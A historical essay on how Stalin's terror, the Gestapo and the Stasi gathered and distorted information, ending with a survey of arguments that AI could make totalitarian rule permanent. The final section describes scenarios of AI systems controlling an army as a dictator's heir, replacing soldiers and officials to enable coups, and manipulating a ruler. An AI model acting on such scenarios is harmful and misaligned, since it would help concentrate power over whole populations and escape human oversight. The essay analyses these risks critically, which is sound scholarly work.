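The largest killing operation shows how Moscow and the regions worked together. On 2 July 1937 Stalin had the Politburo approve a decision, and a telegram told the regions to register former kulaks and criminals who had returned from exile. The regions had five days to reply with how many they proposed to shoot and how many to imprison. Each region also had to name a troika, a three-member tribunal that normally consisted of the NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor.

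Jansen and Petrov (2002) describe what followed in *The Great Terror*, a chapter of their biography of Yezhov. Mironov reported nearly 26,000 people in Western Siberia, 10,924 of them for execution. Nikita Khrushchev, then the party leader in Moscow, reported 41,305, including 8,500 for execution. Yezhov and his deputy Mikhail Frinovsky adjusted the figures, and on 31 July the Politburo approved them as NKVD Order 00447. The order provided for 75,950 executions and 193,000 sentences of eight to ten years in camps or prisons, all to be carried out within four months.

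Each region received two numbers, which officials called limits. The table gives a selection, drawn from Jansen and Petrov, Yezhov's order (1937, abridged in *Mass Repressions*), and The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*.

| Region | Executions | Camp or prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 8,000 | 20,800 |
| Moscow region | 5,000 | 30,000 |
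| Western Siberia | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Leningrad region | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Belorussia | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Azerbaijan | 1,500 | 3,750 |
| Omsk region | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Armenia | 500 | 1,000 |
| Prisoners already in camps | 10,000 | none |
| Whole country | 75,950 | 193,000 |

Yezhov forbade the regions to exceed their limits without approval, but he invited them to request increases. By early October, Western Siberia's troika had sentenced almost 14,000 people to death against a limit of 5,000. Stalin personally raised Omsk's limit for executions from 1,000 to 8,000, and Moscow later let it rise to 11,000. On 10 December the NKVD chief in Omsk reported 11,050 death sentences and asked Yezhov to approve the 50 that exceeded the limit.

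The Politburo's own increases came in bursts. Between late August and mid-December 1937 it added almost 22,500 executions and 16,800 camp terms. The Bukovsky Archive's *31 January 1938, Pb 57/48* (2017) records that on that day the Politburo added 57,200 people in one decision, 48,000 of them for execution, and told the regions without an increase to finish by 15 February. Four days later the party committee in Gorky, on the Volga, telegraphed Stalin that the troika had completed its work and sentenced 9,600 people. The committee asked for 3,000 more executions and 2,000 more camp terms. The Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016) includes the telegram. On 17 February Ukraine's NKVD got an increase of another 30,000.

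By November 1938 the troikas had condemned 767,397 people under the order, 386,798 of them to death, five times the original figure for executions. The online version of Werth's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* reports research by Arseny Roginsky that puts the number shot at 443,220.

The original limits and the Politburo's increases covered about 453,000 people, some 315,000 fewer than the troikas condemned. Jansen and Petrov say that Yezhov approved most of the difference without a Politburo decision, always after a request from the region. They think he was probably acting on Stalin's instructions, either spoken or written on the incoming telegrams, but Stalin's papers in the presidential archive were still closed when they wrote. For a large share of the victims, Stalin's personal approval is therefore only a reasonable inference.

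### Who was pushing whom?

In mid-July 1937 Yezhov called the regional NKVD chiefs to Moscow, and two of them later described the meeting. Mironov recalled that Yezhov threatened and attacked the laggards, had several arrested, and sent the others home depressed. Alexander Uspensky, from Orenburg, recalled his colleagues trying to outdo one another with gigantic numbers. Both men were talking to interrogators after their own arrests, so neither could speak freely, and Mironov had an obvious reason to say that he had acted under duress. Jansen and Petrov found that some of the men he remembered being threatened with arrest were promoted that autumn.

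The two accounts are broadly compatible. If a chief could die for reporting too few enemies, he was safer reporting many. An officer in Western Siberia recalled that the mood "reached ecstasy" when he and his colleagues heard that their province ranked second in the country for liquidating enemies. The contest resembled the rivalry between Nazi agencies, except that Stalin's men asked for permission first and stated their requests as numbers.

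Michael Ellman (2010), in *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447*, judges that the regions played a significant but subordinate part. They influenced the choice of target groups, the size of the limits and the extension of the deadline, and some of them killed without authorisation. Jansen and Petrov regard such excesses as exceptions. The strongest evidence for central control is that Stalin ended the terror with a single memorandum in November 1938, which he could hardly have done if he had lost control of it.

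Stalin had much less control over who died. The NKVD's card files gave his officers a starting list, but the limits came to exceed the number of names on it. Officers then rounded people up at markets and building sites and tortured them until they named others. Before his subordinates had settled whom to shoot, Mironov told them to find places in the woods where they could shoot people and hide the graves under fresh turf. Yezhov told the July meeting that some innocent people would inevitably die too.

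When Moscow did insist on checking individual cases, it could not keep up. In the operations against Poles, Germans and other national minorities, the regions had no numerical limits but had to send lists of the accused, with a summary of each case, to Yezhov and the chief prosecutor. The lists arrived in bound albums, and some waited months for a decision. In September 1938 the Politburo gave up and let regional tribunals pass sentence. The extra review evidently protected few of the accused, since these operations killed 247,157 people, nearly three in four of those sentenced, compared with about half under Order 00447.

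### False reports in the planned economy

In a chapter of *The Great Terror*, Gregory notes that Order 00447 had the form of a Soviet economic plan, with regional targets and regular progress reports. Yet factory managers, unlike the police, almost never asked for higher targets. This is probably because a factory needed coal and spare parts to meet its targets, while a police officer needed only confessions, which he could produce himself. One group leader in Siberia complained that he could process only three cases a day, then submitted 260 capital cases in less than two weeks.

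In the economy, officials lied to keep their targets down. Gregory and Harrison describe how industrial ministries proposed modest plans to Gosplan, the state planning commission, while setting tougher ones for their own factories. This gave them spare capacity that the central authorities did not know about. The ministries also handed in plans at the last minute or left them incomplete, and withheld figures, citing national security. In April 1933 Gosplan complained that it could not use the plans it was getting. Its inspectors also found large enterprises near Moscow that had gone years without an annual plan.

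When results fell short, managers could report output that existed only on paper. Stalin often worried about this "paper fulfillment" in his letters. But the centre made honest fulfilment difficult. Nearly every plan that researchers have found in the ministries' archives is a draft, because any superior could change it at any time. Some disobedience kept the planned economy running. Orders from above often contained mistakes, and factories could carry them out only by striking unauthorised deals with one another, one of which was paid for with a suitcase full of cigarettes.

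Stalin responded by having several bodies watch the same people. Gosplan, the state and party control commissions and the NKVD's economic department all reported on the ministries. Gregory and Harrison think Gosplan was the most useful to him, because its staff had to report honestly but did not have to produce anything. They therefore had less to hide than a minister, who had to make his industry succeed, or appear to.

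The arrangement depended on inspectors not sharing the interests of the people they inspected, and Stalin did not always manage to ensure that. Sergo Ordzhonikidze hunted disloyal managers while he ran the party's control commission, then ardently defended them after Stalin made him minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich stood up for the general interest while he supervised transport for the party, but began demanding more rails and investment as soon as he became transport minister. Both men were among Stalin's closest allies, so better vetting would not have solved the problem.

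Stalin could override any of them, but only one decision at a time. His subordinates learned to refer everything to him, since he could not blame them for choices he had made himself. Gregory and Harrison call this the "dictator's curse". In 1934 Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings, or more than 200 eight-hour days. In September 1933 he raged at his colleagues for burying him in drafts about educational establishments and told them to decide for themselves. A few weeks later he scolded the Politburo for departing from his instructions on distributing tractors.

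### Bad intelligence and the fear of conspiracy

James Harris, whom Khlevniuk counts among historians with revisionist leanings, links this misinformation to the terror. In *The Great Fear* (2016) he argues that Stalin and his circle sincerely believed in a vast conspiracy, because the people who gathered their intelligence had been looking for one since the 1920s. Agents abroad passed on rumours of invasion, and interrogators at home extracted confessions that confirmed them. Some of the danger was real, since Germany and Japan were hostile and arming. But according to an essay at History News Network, the violence Stalin meant as protection against a fifth column badly weakened the country.

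Officials routinely protected themselves by cultivating friends and covering for one another. Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, found that Stalin's leadership often took these connections as proof of treason, deliberate or not, and responded with new repression. Each wave of arrests then gave the survivors more reason to hide things. Getty, working earlier from the Smolensk files, could not tell foot-dragging from sabotage, and he thought that Stalin saw no difference between them.

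Harris's argument helps to explain how a dictator with so many informants could believe so much that was false. But it understates Stalin's own role if we take it to mean that others misled him. In Western Siberia his police chief had asked for the conspiracy before anyone reported it, and Stalin directed the preparations for the first Moscow show trial. In September 1937 he wrote "Very good!" on a report about the arrests of Poles and told Yezhov to go on digging up "this Polish espionage mud". He may well have believed in the spies, but he had rewarded people for finding them and left nobody in a position to tell him they did not exist.

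Stalin could therefore destroy anyone he chose, and large categories of people he had never heard of, but he often could not find out what was happening in his own ministries or get a routine order carried out. He could kill on this scale by using quotas, lists and men who were afraid to fall behind, but to run an industry he needed true reports from people who would suffer for making them. Slow communications were seldom the main difficulty. The telegram from Gorky asking for 3,000 more executions reached the Central Committee in 99 minutes, but Stalin could not have learned by telegraph, however fast, whether any of the 9,600 people already sentenced had done anything wrong.

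## What the secret police knew and what people thought: findings since 1990

For decades after the war, historians commonly pictured the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, as seeing and hearing everything. Nazi propaganda had encouraged that belief from the start. In August 1933 a Kiel newspaper told its readers that the secret police "sees, hears and knows everything". The branch for the surrounding district then had about 25 staff. Mallmann, in *Social Penetration and Police Action*, argues that the picture also suited many Germans after 1945, because an all-powerful police force seemed to explain why everyone else had gone along.

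Fire and bombing destroyed nearly all the files that scholars could have used to test this. By chance, about 70,000 case files survived in Düsseldorf, 19,000 in Würzburg and 12,000 in Speyer, according to Robert Gellately (2015), in *The Gestapo*. Scholars could have read them from 1945, but few did. Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, made an early study of the reports people brought to the Gestapo, using a random sample of the Düsseldorf files. He died and nobody continued the project.

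Gellately took up the question in *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), drawing mainly on the Würzburg files. According to Lessmann's (1991) review, he concentrated on cases in which the police enforced racial policy against Jews and Polish forced labourers, and asked who had prompted each investigation. Mallmann and Gerhard Paul were meanwhile studying all the groups the Gestapo persecuted in the Saar, an industrial region on the French border. Much like Gellately, they concluded that the Gestapo had too few people to watch the population and depended on others for information.

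### Watchers and watched

Mallmann calculates that Prussia had one Gestapo officer for every 25,000 people in 1935, and that Saxony, a more urban state, had one for about every 10,500 a year or two later. The British historian Frank McDonough puts the Gestapo's peak strength inside Germany at 16,000 active officers in 1944, or one for every 4,100 of the country's 66 million people. His figures in The Irish Times' *Careless whispers* also show that coverage was uneven. Düsseldorf had 126 officers for half a million people in 1937, Essen had 43 for 650,000, and most country towns had none. In Würzburg, 22 officials were responsible for all of Lower Franconia, a region of more than 840,000 people, according to Far Outliers' *Denunciations Aid Understaffed Police* (2009).

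An officer with 25,000 people in his charge who did nothing but watch them for fifty hours a week would have about seven seconds a week for each person. At the 1944 ratio, he would have 44 seconds. Following suspects was hardly more practical. Keeping one person in view day and night takes at least three officers working eight hours each, so the entire Würzburg office could have followed at most seven people. Mallmann found that the Gestapo shadowed suspects only occasionally, in the last stages of an investigation, and that the shadowing very often failed.

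Informers extended the Gestapo's reach, though by less than people imagined. The Nuremberg office, which covered 2.7 million people in northern Bavaria, had 80 to 100 informers in 1943 and 1944. Saarbrücken had 50 in 1939. Both offices had more officers than informers. These counts may be somewhat low. Evans (2007), in *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany*, cites newer research on Koblenz and Trier, where the Gestapo used paid informers extensively and also kept a register of unpaid ones.

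### How the Gestapo heard about people

Much of what the Gestapo knew came from denunciations, in which ordinary people reported others to the authorities. The share depends on which cases one counts. The historian Norbert Frei collected several of the competing estimates in *¿Miedo a la Gestapo?* (1996), and the table lists them with others.

| Place | What the historians counted | Share begun by denunciation | Given by |
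|---|---|---|---|
| Würzburg | Sexual relations between Jews and other Germans | 54% | Frei |
| Würzburg | Friendship with Jews | 59% | Frei |
| Lower Franconia, Saar, Krefeld, Schleswig-Holstein | Malicious gossip, race-law offences, forbidden contact with foreigners, foreign radio | 55–80% | Mallmann |
| Würzburg and Saarbrücken | All Gestapo arrests | 80% | Frei |
| Düsseldorf | Investigations of political suspects | 26% | Lessmann |
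| Cologne | Everyone registered in the Gestapo's files | 15% at most | Frei |

The high figures mostly come from offences that people committed at home. Only a neighbour, relative or lodger was likely to know that someone listened to the BBC or had a Jewish lover. The sociologist Karl-Heinz Reuband therefore warns in *Denunziation im Dritten Reich* against using the share of denunciations to measure support for the regime. For Polish workers' forbidden friendships with Germans, denunciation was the largest source of cases in almost all of the three regions that Gellately sampled later. The University of Oregon, which reproduces his data, notes that the Gestapo discovered none of these cases by its own observation.

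In Düsseldorf, where the count covered political suspects of every kind, denunciation was still the largest single source of cases, but it accounted for only about a quarter of them. The rest came from party offices, the ordinary police, informers and the Gestapo's own officers.

Denouncers often had private reasons. A judge's wife in Frankfurt, jealous of her husband's friendship with two Jewish girls, asked the Gestapo to send the girls east so that he could no longer meet them. Neither the Gestapo nor the residents' registration office had them on record as Jews, so her denunciation gave the state information it lacked. The girls were deported on the next transport. Mallmann tells the story to show that a denouncer did not have to be a committed antisemite to take part in the Holocaust.

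Private motives made the information unreliable, too. McDonough cites an estimate that about 40 per cent of denunciations were personally motivated. In a sample of cases from the Würzburg area that began with tip-offs, only a fifth reached court, and three-quarters ended without a conviction. The police still investigated each allegation thoroughly, and an innocent person could suffer badly during the investigation. In Essen, a neighbour of Peter Holdenberg, a disabled 64-year-old bookseller, listened at the wall and reported him for hearing the BBC. Holdenberg told the Gestapo that she had a grudge against him, and hanged himself in his cell that evening.

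The Nazi regime was unsure whether to encourage denunciations. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police, planned a "people's information service" with penalties for anyone who failed to report an offence, but the regime abandoned the plan in 1939 for fear of damaging national solidarity. The justice ministry wrote in 1943 that the denouncer was "the biggest scoundrel in the whole country". Hitler complained about the snooping. According to Gellately, the Nazis eventually decided that too many tips were better than too few, because they wanted to control more of people's social and sexual lives than any earlier German government had.

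### Did Germans police themselves?

Gellately concluded that Nazi Germany had developed "a kind of auto-policing". Other historians accepted his evidence that the Gestapo was small but disputed this phrase.

Evans objects that people denounced offenders to the authorities, not to each other, and that without the Gestapo and the courts a denunciation would have been idle talk. He adds that denunciations were rare. Lippe, a district of 176,000 people, had between three and 51 a year. Many denouncers were hardly ordinary citizens, since 42 per cent of those in Augsburg belonged to the Nazi party. The historian Bernward Dörner makes a similar point with national figures in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation* (2001). In 1937 the Gestapo recorded 17,168 reports of malicious gossip, the crime of spreading rumours about the regime or insulting its leaders. That is about one for every 4,000 Germans.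 Any critical comment could count as an offence, so hundreds of thousands of punishable remarks must have gone unreported.

Dörner does not think this weakened the regime. Denouncers were a minority, but there were enough of them that people in any group had to consider that one might be present. Even a small chance of being reported could deter someone from telling five colleagues a joke about Göring.

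Eric Johnson, an American historian, answered Gellately in 1999, using court files from Cologne and Gestapo files from Krefeld. He argued that a small police force was enough because it left most Germans alone and concentrated on Jews, communists and a few other groups, whom it pursued brutally and on its own initiative. A table from his book, in the University of Oregon's *Social Characteristics of Defendants in the Krefeld Gestapo Case Files, 1933-1945*, shows that Jews were 16 per cent of the Gestapo's defendants in Krefeld up to 1939 and 31 per cent from 1940. They had made up less than 1 per cent of Germany's population when Hitler took power. *The Third Reich*, a chapter on whether Germany was a police state or a self-policing society, calls Johnson's argument persuasive.

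Gellately and Johnson disagree less than the labels suggest, because they studied different parts of the Gestapo's work. Gellately studied the enforcement of rules about private life, which depended on people informing the police. Johnson gave more weight to people the Gestapo had already marked as enemies, whom it could pursue without waiting for a denunciation. Johnson's explanation fits effective domination better, because communists could organise a resistance and a man who listened to the BBC generally could not.

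Evans also argues, against both, that counting only Gestapo officers leaves out the many other people who kept watch. The party put a warden in charge of each block of houses. The warden noted who hung out a flag on Hitler's birthday, kept an eye on former Social Democrats, and could stop a family's welfare payments. By the start of the war there were about two million wardens, assistants and deputies in a country of 80 million, or one for every 40 people. Officials of the Labour Front could move a troublesome worker to a worse job. Dörner adds that every state and party office had to report to the Gestapo any hostile behaviour it noticed.

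So the surveillance involved few trained officers who could investigate someone, but many people who might notice a missing flag. A block warden could see whether a family conformed, but he would have had much more trouble finding out what they said after he left.

### How informers broke the resistance, and whom they missed

The Gestapo was most effective against the communists. It took over the card indexes, most of the staff and even the informers of the political police who had watched them under the Weimar Republic. McDonough reports that, of 422 leading Communist Party officials, 219 were in custody by October 1935, 125 were in exile, 24 were dead, 42 had left the party and 12 were still at large.

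Denunciations were of limited use against underground groups, whose members hid what they were doing from their neighbours. The Gestapo needed informers inside the groups. It usually recruited people the group already trusted, often by offering a prisoner his freedom, and rarely sent in an agent under a false identity. In 1937 Heinrich Müller, later the head of the Gestapo, told his officers to consider every communist they arrested as a possible informer. Mallmann judges that most resistance groups fell this way, and that a handful of informers was usually enough. The Social Democrats in exile were so worried about informers that between 1933 and 1936 they circulated 17 lists naming 405 supposedly unreliable members. In southern Bavaria, Frei writes, the Gestapo controlled the communist underground so thoroughly that it used an informer to set up new resistance cells, which it then destroyed.

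But coverage had large gaps. No informer got into the communist groups that re-formed in Thuringia and around Mansfeld during the war. In autumn 1943 the Düsseldorf office had informers in only 107 of the 155 larger forced-labour camps in its region. Some of those informers reported nothing, so Mallmann thinks the office effectively covered fewer than half of the camps. Some informers had signed up only to stay out of prison, and they protected their old comrades. Others invented accusations to keep their pay.

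The most serious gap was among the officers, aristocrats and senior officials behind the attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944. Mallmann knows of one informer in these circles, a doctor named Paul Reckzeh, who exposed a discussion group in late 1943. The Gestapo did not look for conspirators among such people because it did not regard them as enemies. Concentrating on known opponents let a small force suppress them, but it left the men physically closest to Hitler comparatively free to plot.

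### A much denser system: the Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had far more people than the Gestapo, in a much smaller country. *Murder, Denunciation and Criminal Policing in Weimar Berlin* notes that the Stasi's archives, once opened, showed that hundreds of thousands of citizens had at some time served as informal collaborators. The usual estimates for 1989 are about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers, in a population of a little over 16 million. The Stasi therefore had one employee for every 180 people, while the Gestapo had one officer for every 4,100 Germans in 1944. Including informers, the Stasi had one person for about every 60.

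The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The Stasi's staff included guards, passport officers and foreign spies, and the Gestapo figure leaves out the block wardens. Still, the Stasi could do things the Gestapo could not. It had informers at the top of the small opposition groups, and two men who led new parties in 1989 and 1990, Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, turned out to have worked for it. Its officers also knew that discontent was spreading, even among loyal party members.

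The Stasi could not know how many people would join a demonstration once they saw others doing so, because most of those people did not know it themselves. Information about the crowds also could not determine whether anyone would shoot at them, and in Leipzig in October 1989 the security forces held back. Too little information was therefore not the main reason the Stasi failed. It knew who the dissidents were, but the regime fell largely because of people who had not been dissidents until that autumn.

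### What fear did to the evidence

In 1933, three-quarters of the malicious-gossip cases before the court in Augsburg began with remarks overheard in a pub. By 1939, the share had fallen to one in ten. Evans and McDonough both conclude that people had learned to keep quiet.

That is the most likely reading, though the figures are shares of cases, not counts. If reports from workplaces and stairwells had increased, the pubs' share would have fallen even if drinkers talked as freely as before. But interviews also support this reading. In the 1990s Johnson and Reuband surveyed elderly Germans, most of whom recalled having to be careful with strangers and with anyone they knew to be a Nazi. One said that people stopped speaking to each other.

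Only a small minority of the same respondents said they had ever feared arrest. Johnson and Reuband took this as evidence that the regime seldom needed terror to keep people loyal. Yet people who have stopped saying dangerous things have less reason to fear arrest, so their answers may show only how well they had adapted. Evans also points out that most of those interviewed had been children or young adults under Hitler. In Berlin, 62 per cent of those born between 1923 and 1928 admitted they had been mainly positive about Nazism, compared with 35 per cent of those born between 1911 and 1916.

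Fear therefore hindered the police as well as helping them. In 1933 a pub landlord could have told the police what his customers thought of Hitler, but by 1939 he would have heard much less, whatever they thought. Saying in public what is safe instead of what one thinks is called preference falsification, and it would also distort the data an AI used to learn about a population.

The regime spoiled its elections in the same way. In the plebiscites of 1934 and 1938, storm troopers marched voters to the polls, officials in many places removed the booths, and suspected opponents received specially marked ballot papers. In some areas there were more "yes" votes than voters. Evans thinks Hitler might have lost an honest vote in 1934 on his becoming head of state, but would probably have won one in 1938 on the union with Austria. Hitler could not have learned which of the two was more popular from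 the official results, which were around or above 90 per cent each time.

### The secret mood reports

Nazi leaders could not learn what people thought from the press or elections, so they had officials find out in secret. Mayors, party offices and the Gestapo sent in reports on the public mood, and the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, compiled a national series of them. The Soviet police and party produced similar summaries for their leaders.

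In November 1938, shortly after the pogrom, the Gestapo in Bielefeld asked local officials how people had reacted to it. The historians Schrafstetter and Steinweis quote the reply of the mayor of Borgentreich, a rural district in Westphalia. He wrote that many local people had not seen the point of the pogrom, or had not wanted to see it. Some pitied the Jews, whose property was in ruins and whose men were in concentration camps. He estimated that at least 60 per cent of local people thought this way, a figure that can have rested on little more than his own impressions.

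The letter is frank, and the Gestapo would hardly have welcomed it. It suggests that reports on the opinions of unnamed people could be more honest than the grain figures and factory returns that reached Stalin. A mayor could report that his district pitied the Jews without admitting that he had missed a target, although a more timid man might still have softened the news. Frei judges that the SD's national reports were fairly close to reality.

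Kershaw used such reports for his 1983 study of popular opinion in Bavaria. Historians can check them against the accounts that Social Democrats inside Germany smuggled to their exiled leaders, which had the opposite bias. If a Nazi official and a socialist describe the same grumbling about prices, it probably happened. Kershaw found that propaganda worked best where it built on beliefs people already held. It had much less effect on Catholics and former Social Democrats, who had formed their opinions before 1933.

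The leaders learned from all this roughly what the public thought of them. Evans writes that by 1939 they knew most Germans gave little more than lip service to the ideals the regime proclaimed most loudly. But the reports could not show how many people held an opinion, or how strongly. An official could record the complaints that reached him, but not the views of people who had stopped complaining, and he could not tell whether they were silent because they were content or because they were afraid. Lessmann notes that the Nazi leadership also feared that the large number of denunciations was distorting the people's true opinion.

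### Domination with few watchers

None of these gaps let an organised opposition in Germany take power, in large part because the regime had used open violence first. In 1933 it held perhaps 100,000 people without trial, and at least 600 died in custody. It banned every other party and seized the trade unions' offices and money. By 1935 it had released most of the prisoners from the camps, though the ordinary state prisons held 23,000 political offenders. After that, the Gestapo had to stop broken organisations from re-forming, which takes far fewer people than watching everyone.

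Consent also helped the regime keep control. Frei thinks there was so little dissent in the prosperous years before the war that the Gestapo was almost dispensable for repressing most Germans, and that knowing it existed was enough. Evans gives fear a much larger role. Historians cannot separate the effects of consent and fear exactly, because even a block warden could not easily tell who approved of Hitler and who was afraid of him.

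Occupied Poland shows how much depended on these other conditions. At the end of 1942 the Germans had about 2,000 Gestapo and criminal police in the General Government, the part of Poland they ruled without annexing it. Its population was around 15 million, so it had more of these police per person than Prussia had in 1935. The Germans also killed on a scale they never attempted against ordinary Germans. Yet the Poles built a large underground army, which fought the Germans for Warsaw in 1944. Poles had no mass Nazi party of their own, and far fewer Poles than Germans wanted Germany to win.

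The Nazi regime, then, dominated Germany effectively despite thin surveillance and considerable ignorance of what people thought. Even when its support fell away late in the war, as Dörner stresses, the regime kept its hold until the Allied armies arrived.

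## Claims that technology could remove the old limits, 2005 to 2026

In an October 2005 post on the website Econlib, the American economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. He reasoned that if such regimes always fail quickly, they hardly belong among the great dangers to humanity. But if Hitler and the communist rulers were merely unlucky or careless, a later ruler could learn from their mistakes. The post previewed his chapter *The totalitarian threat* in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He called the danger stable totalitarianism, a term that now means a totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or indefinitely.

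### Successors and the world outside

Caplan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Opponents at home did not bring down Hitler, Stalin or Mao. Hitler lost a war, and the other two ruled until they died.
2. Totalitarian rule ended in the Soviet Union and China because later leaders no longer wanted to pay for it in lives and wealth.
3. Those leaders had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.
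4. New technology could keep doubters out of the leadership or keep a leader alive indefinitely, and a world government would leave no freer country to look at.
5. A future totalitarian regime could therefore last far longer than those of the twentieth century.

Caplan rejects the common view that communism fell because it did not work. Stalin and Mao were secure while their policies starved millions, and reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the Politburo could have saved the Soviet Union in 1985 by considering only hardliners for the post that went to Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Mao could have made continuity more likely by killing every suspected reformer, including Deng Xiaoping.

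The comparison with freer countries puts a totalitarian regime in a dilemma. If it shuts itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, it cannot borrow ideas and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. If it stays open, its future leaders see how other people live. A single totalitarian state covering the world would escape the dilemma. A few totalitarian states that divided the world among themselves, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would largely escape it too, since each would only have to keep up with other stagnant countries.

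Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make totalitarian regimes last longer. Real regimes lacked the two-way television sets that police use to watch people in Orwell's novel, but they were extremely stable as long as their leaders stayed committed. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who endangered it were secret doubters inside the party, and finding them would take something closer to mind reading. Caplan therefore worried about brain scans, drugs that make people docile, and genetic tests for an independent temperament.

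Like Behrends and Linz, he traces the Soviet collapse to leaders who would not use force. But he does not distinguish the end of the terror from the end of the regime. The Soviet party kept power through four changes of leader after Stalin's death, with far less killing, and lost it under the fifth new leader. North Korea's regime has survived two transfers of power from father to son.

Caplan considers Nazi Germany his clearest case, though historians disagree about it more than he suggests. He writes that Hitler would probably have stayed dictator for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, and notes that the generals were more cautious than Hitler. Their caution is evidence that nobody pushed Hitler into war from below, but it does not show that his regime could have done without war. Kershaw and Mommsen thought the Nazi state could never have become stable, while Hachtmann thinks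 its networks held it together until the defeat.

### Too much information at the centre

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) began from a different weakness. He describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship gathers them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process so much information fast enough to decide well. Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet economy lagged far behind the American one.

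He then adds that AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and that machine learning works better with more data. A government that ignored privacy and put everything about a billion people into one database would get much better algorithms than one with partial records of a million. Harari concludes that the desire to concentrate information and power, which was the main handicap of twentieth-century dictators, may become a decisive advantage in the twenty-first century.

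Stalin did suffer from overload, and a machine that could read the drafts his colleagues sent him would have helped. But his ministries also withheld and falsified figures because accurate ones would have hurt them, and a machine that read the false figures faster would still have reached the wrong conclusions. Caplan recognized this problem, observing that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to pass on bad news because warning of a disaster comes close to dissent.

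In his best example, Harari imagines a government that orders all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to hand over their medical records, which would give it an immense advantage in genetic research. That is plausible, but people cannot change their genes out of fear, so the example doesn't show whether AI could detect a factory manager's false production figures or pretence in a frightened population.

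Harari's account fits Hitler, who avoided reading documents, less well than Stalin. If Hitler was badly informed, too much information was not the main reason. A computer could have centralised his government's paperwork, but only if he and its rival agencies had been willing to share it.

Harari also goes beyond efficiency and imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that record what they do and say, along with their blood pressure and brain activity. Someone whose readings showed anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in a prison camp the next day. Arendt thought a state might one day map everyone's acquaintances but could never know what was in their hearts. Harari suggests that a government might eventually know that too, although he offers the bracelet as a thought experiment, not as evidence.

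In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Noah Harari said that the Securitate, the Romanian secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height but still could not keep track of everyone all the time. He said phones, cameras and drones could do this much more easily, and AI could replace the human analysts. Romania had about 23 million people in the late 1980s, so by his figures there was one watcher for every 52 of them, a slightly denser network than the Stasi's. Yet Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in December 1989 after crowds turned against him and the army changed sides. Better tracking of the population would not necessarily have kept the army loyal.

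In 2018 Harari also wrote that AI would probably always obey its human masters, but he changed his mind. In the later interview he said that the biggest threat to autocrats had usually come from their own subordinates, and that an autocrat who gave AI too much power might become its puppet. This is the principal–agent problem again, with AI as the agent instead of a human official. He said that an AI would have to get past courts, legislators and the press to take over a democracy, but in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

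### An AI as the dictator's heir

In 2024 Stephen Clare made a broader argument in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He names three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home and succession. He argues that advanced AI could overcome all three, so a regime that had it might last for millennia.

A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or frighten them into submission. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could find and crush resistance before it became a threat. The ruler could also direct an AI system that controlled the army, the police and the computer networks to keep pursuing his goals after his death. The system would not age, and error-correcting software and multiple copies could stop its goals from drifting.

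Resistance at home has the weakest historical support of the three threats. Clare lists four regimes that fell to foreign armies (Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia) and cites the Soviet Union as an example of the succession problem, but he names no totalitarian regime that a resistance movement overthrew. Caplan and Behrends would not expect him to find many. Much of the technology Clare discusses would therefore protect a ruler from the opponents who have least often brought such rulers down. East Germany in 1989 is perhaps his best case, but the Stasi already knew who the dissidents were.

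The newest part of the argument is that an AI could succeed the ruler. Caplan had imagined longer-lived leaders and more strictly tested heirs, but not an heir that could not die. However, an AI could copy the ruler's instructions perfectly and still have to decide how to apply them. If ordered to preserve the regime, it would have to judge whether an economic reform saved the regime or betrayed it, as Stalin's human successors did. To be sure of the handover, the ruler would also have to give the AI control of the army while he was alive, which would expose him to the danger Harari describes.

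The claim about foreign rivals depends on how long a technological lead lasts. Nick Bostrom, an editor of Caplan's chapter, had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. The history of the atomic bomb supports him, since the American monopoly lasted only four years before Stalin had a bomb too.

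AI may not follow the same course. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, points out in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader's advantage may grow. Atomic bombs, by contrast, did not help anyone design better ones. We cannot tell from the history of the Nazi and Soviet regimes how much this difference matters.

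80,000 Hours concedes that no state has come close to permanent domination of this kind. But Clare defines totalitarian regimes by "the complete, enforced subservience of the entire populace to the state". Neither Hitler's Germany nor Stalin's Soviet Union meets that definition if hundreds of thousands of Germans made punishable remarks that nobody reported and Soviet factories depended on unauthorised deals. His argument works just as well, however, if we define totalitarianism by its aim instead.

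### Soldiers, officials and allies

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the Oxford research centre Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar conclude that AI could let one person, or a very small group, seize a state and hold it without needing anyone else's cooperation. They reason that even dictators rely on soldiers to supply force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Because these people can refuse, power never rests entirely with one person. They argue that AI systems better than the best human experts could replace these people and be loyal to a single individual.

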